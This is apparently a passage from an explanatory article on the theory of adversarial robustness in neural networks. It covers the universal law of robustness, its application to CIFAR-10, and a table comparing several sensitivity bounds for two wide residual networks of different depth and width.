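The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) recovers the original rate with different constants, then extends it to other kinds of data.

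For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, close to the size of the matched pair. This is probably a coincidence, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. For handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke consider an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of 784. A value of 150 for CIFAR-10 would require 7.5 million parameters, fewer than any network in the grid.

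The law supports the general finding that larger networks are more robust, but it offers almost no guidance on how to balance depth and width. Its simplest version gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of the order √(nd/(Dp)) for networks with D layers, which seems to favour depth. Bubeck and Sellke then derive a stronger version that replaces D with the logarithm of a product over the layers. Each layer's factor is the most it can stretch its input, or 1 if it can only shrink it. If this product stays moderate, the bound hardly depends on depth. They leave the true role of depth open.

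### Theory and the matched pair

Applying each formula to the matched pair shows how far theory is from experiment. The law of robustness allows for convolutions and shortcuts, but the upper bounds in the next table are for fully connected networks. For those bounds, the table treats both networks as fully connected and uses the number of channels in the last stage as the width, so these figures are only illustrations. The table uses Zhu and colleagues' form of the bound by Huang and colleagues, who also ran the 125-network study.

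| Result | Type of bound on sensitivity | Change from WRN-28-20 to WRN-46-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | upper | 11% higher |
| Zhu and colleagues, He initialisation | upper | about 1.9 times as high |
| Zhu and colleagues, LeCun initialisation | upper | about 1/270 as high |
| Huang and colleagues | upper | over 100 million times as high |
| Bubeck and Sellke, simple version | lower | 22% lower |
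| Bubeck and Sellke, stronger version | lower | almost unchanged, if the layer product is similar |

The deeper network's measured robust accuracy was less than one point higher. Bounds that disagree by many orders of magnitude, and even on the direction of the effect, can't explain such a small difference. A network with a higher upper bound also isn't necessarily more sensitive, and training won't necessarily reach a lower minimum.

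The explanations in the experimental papers, such as Mądry and colleagues' argument about complicated decision boundaries and Xie and Yuille's about underfitting, are conjectures, and they concern a network's size more than its balance of depth and width. Deeper networks may be able to form a complicated boundary with fewer weights than wider ones. That would explain an advantage of depth at equal size, but it is also a conjecture.
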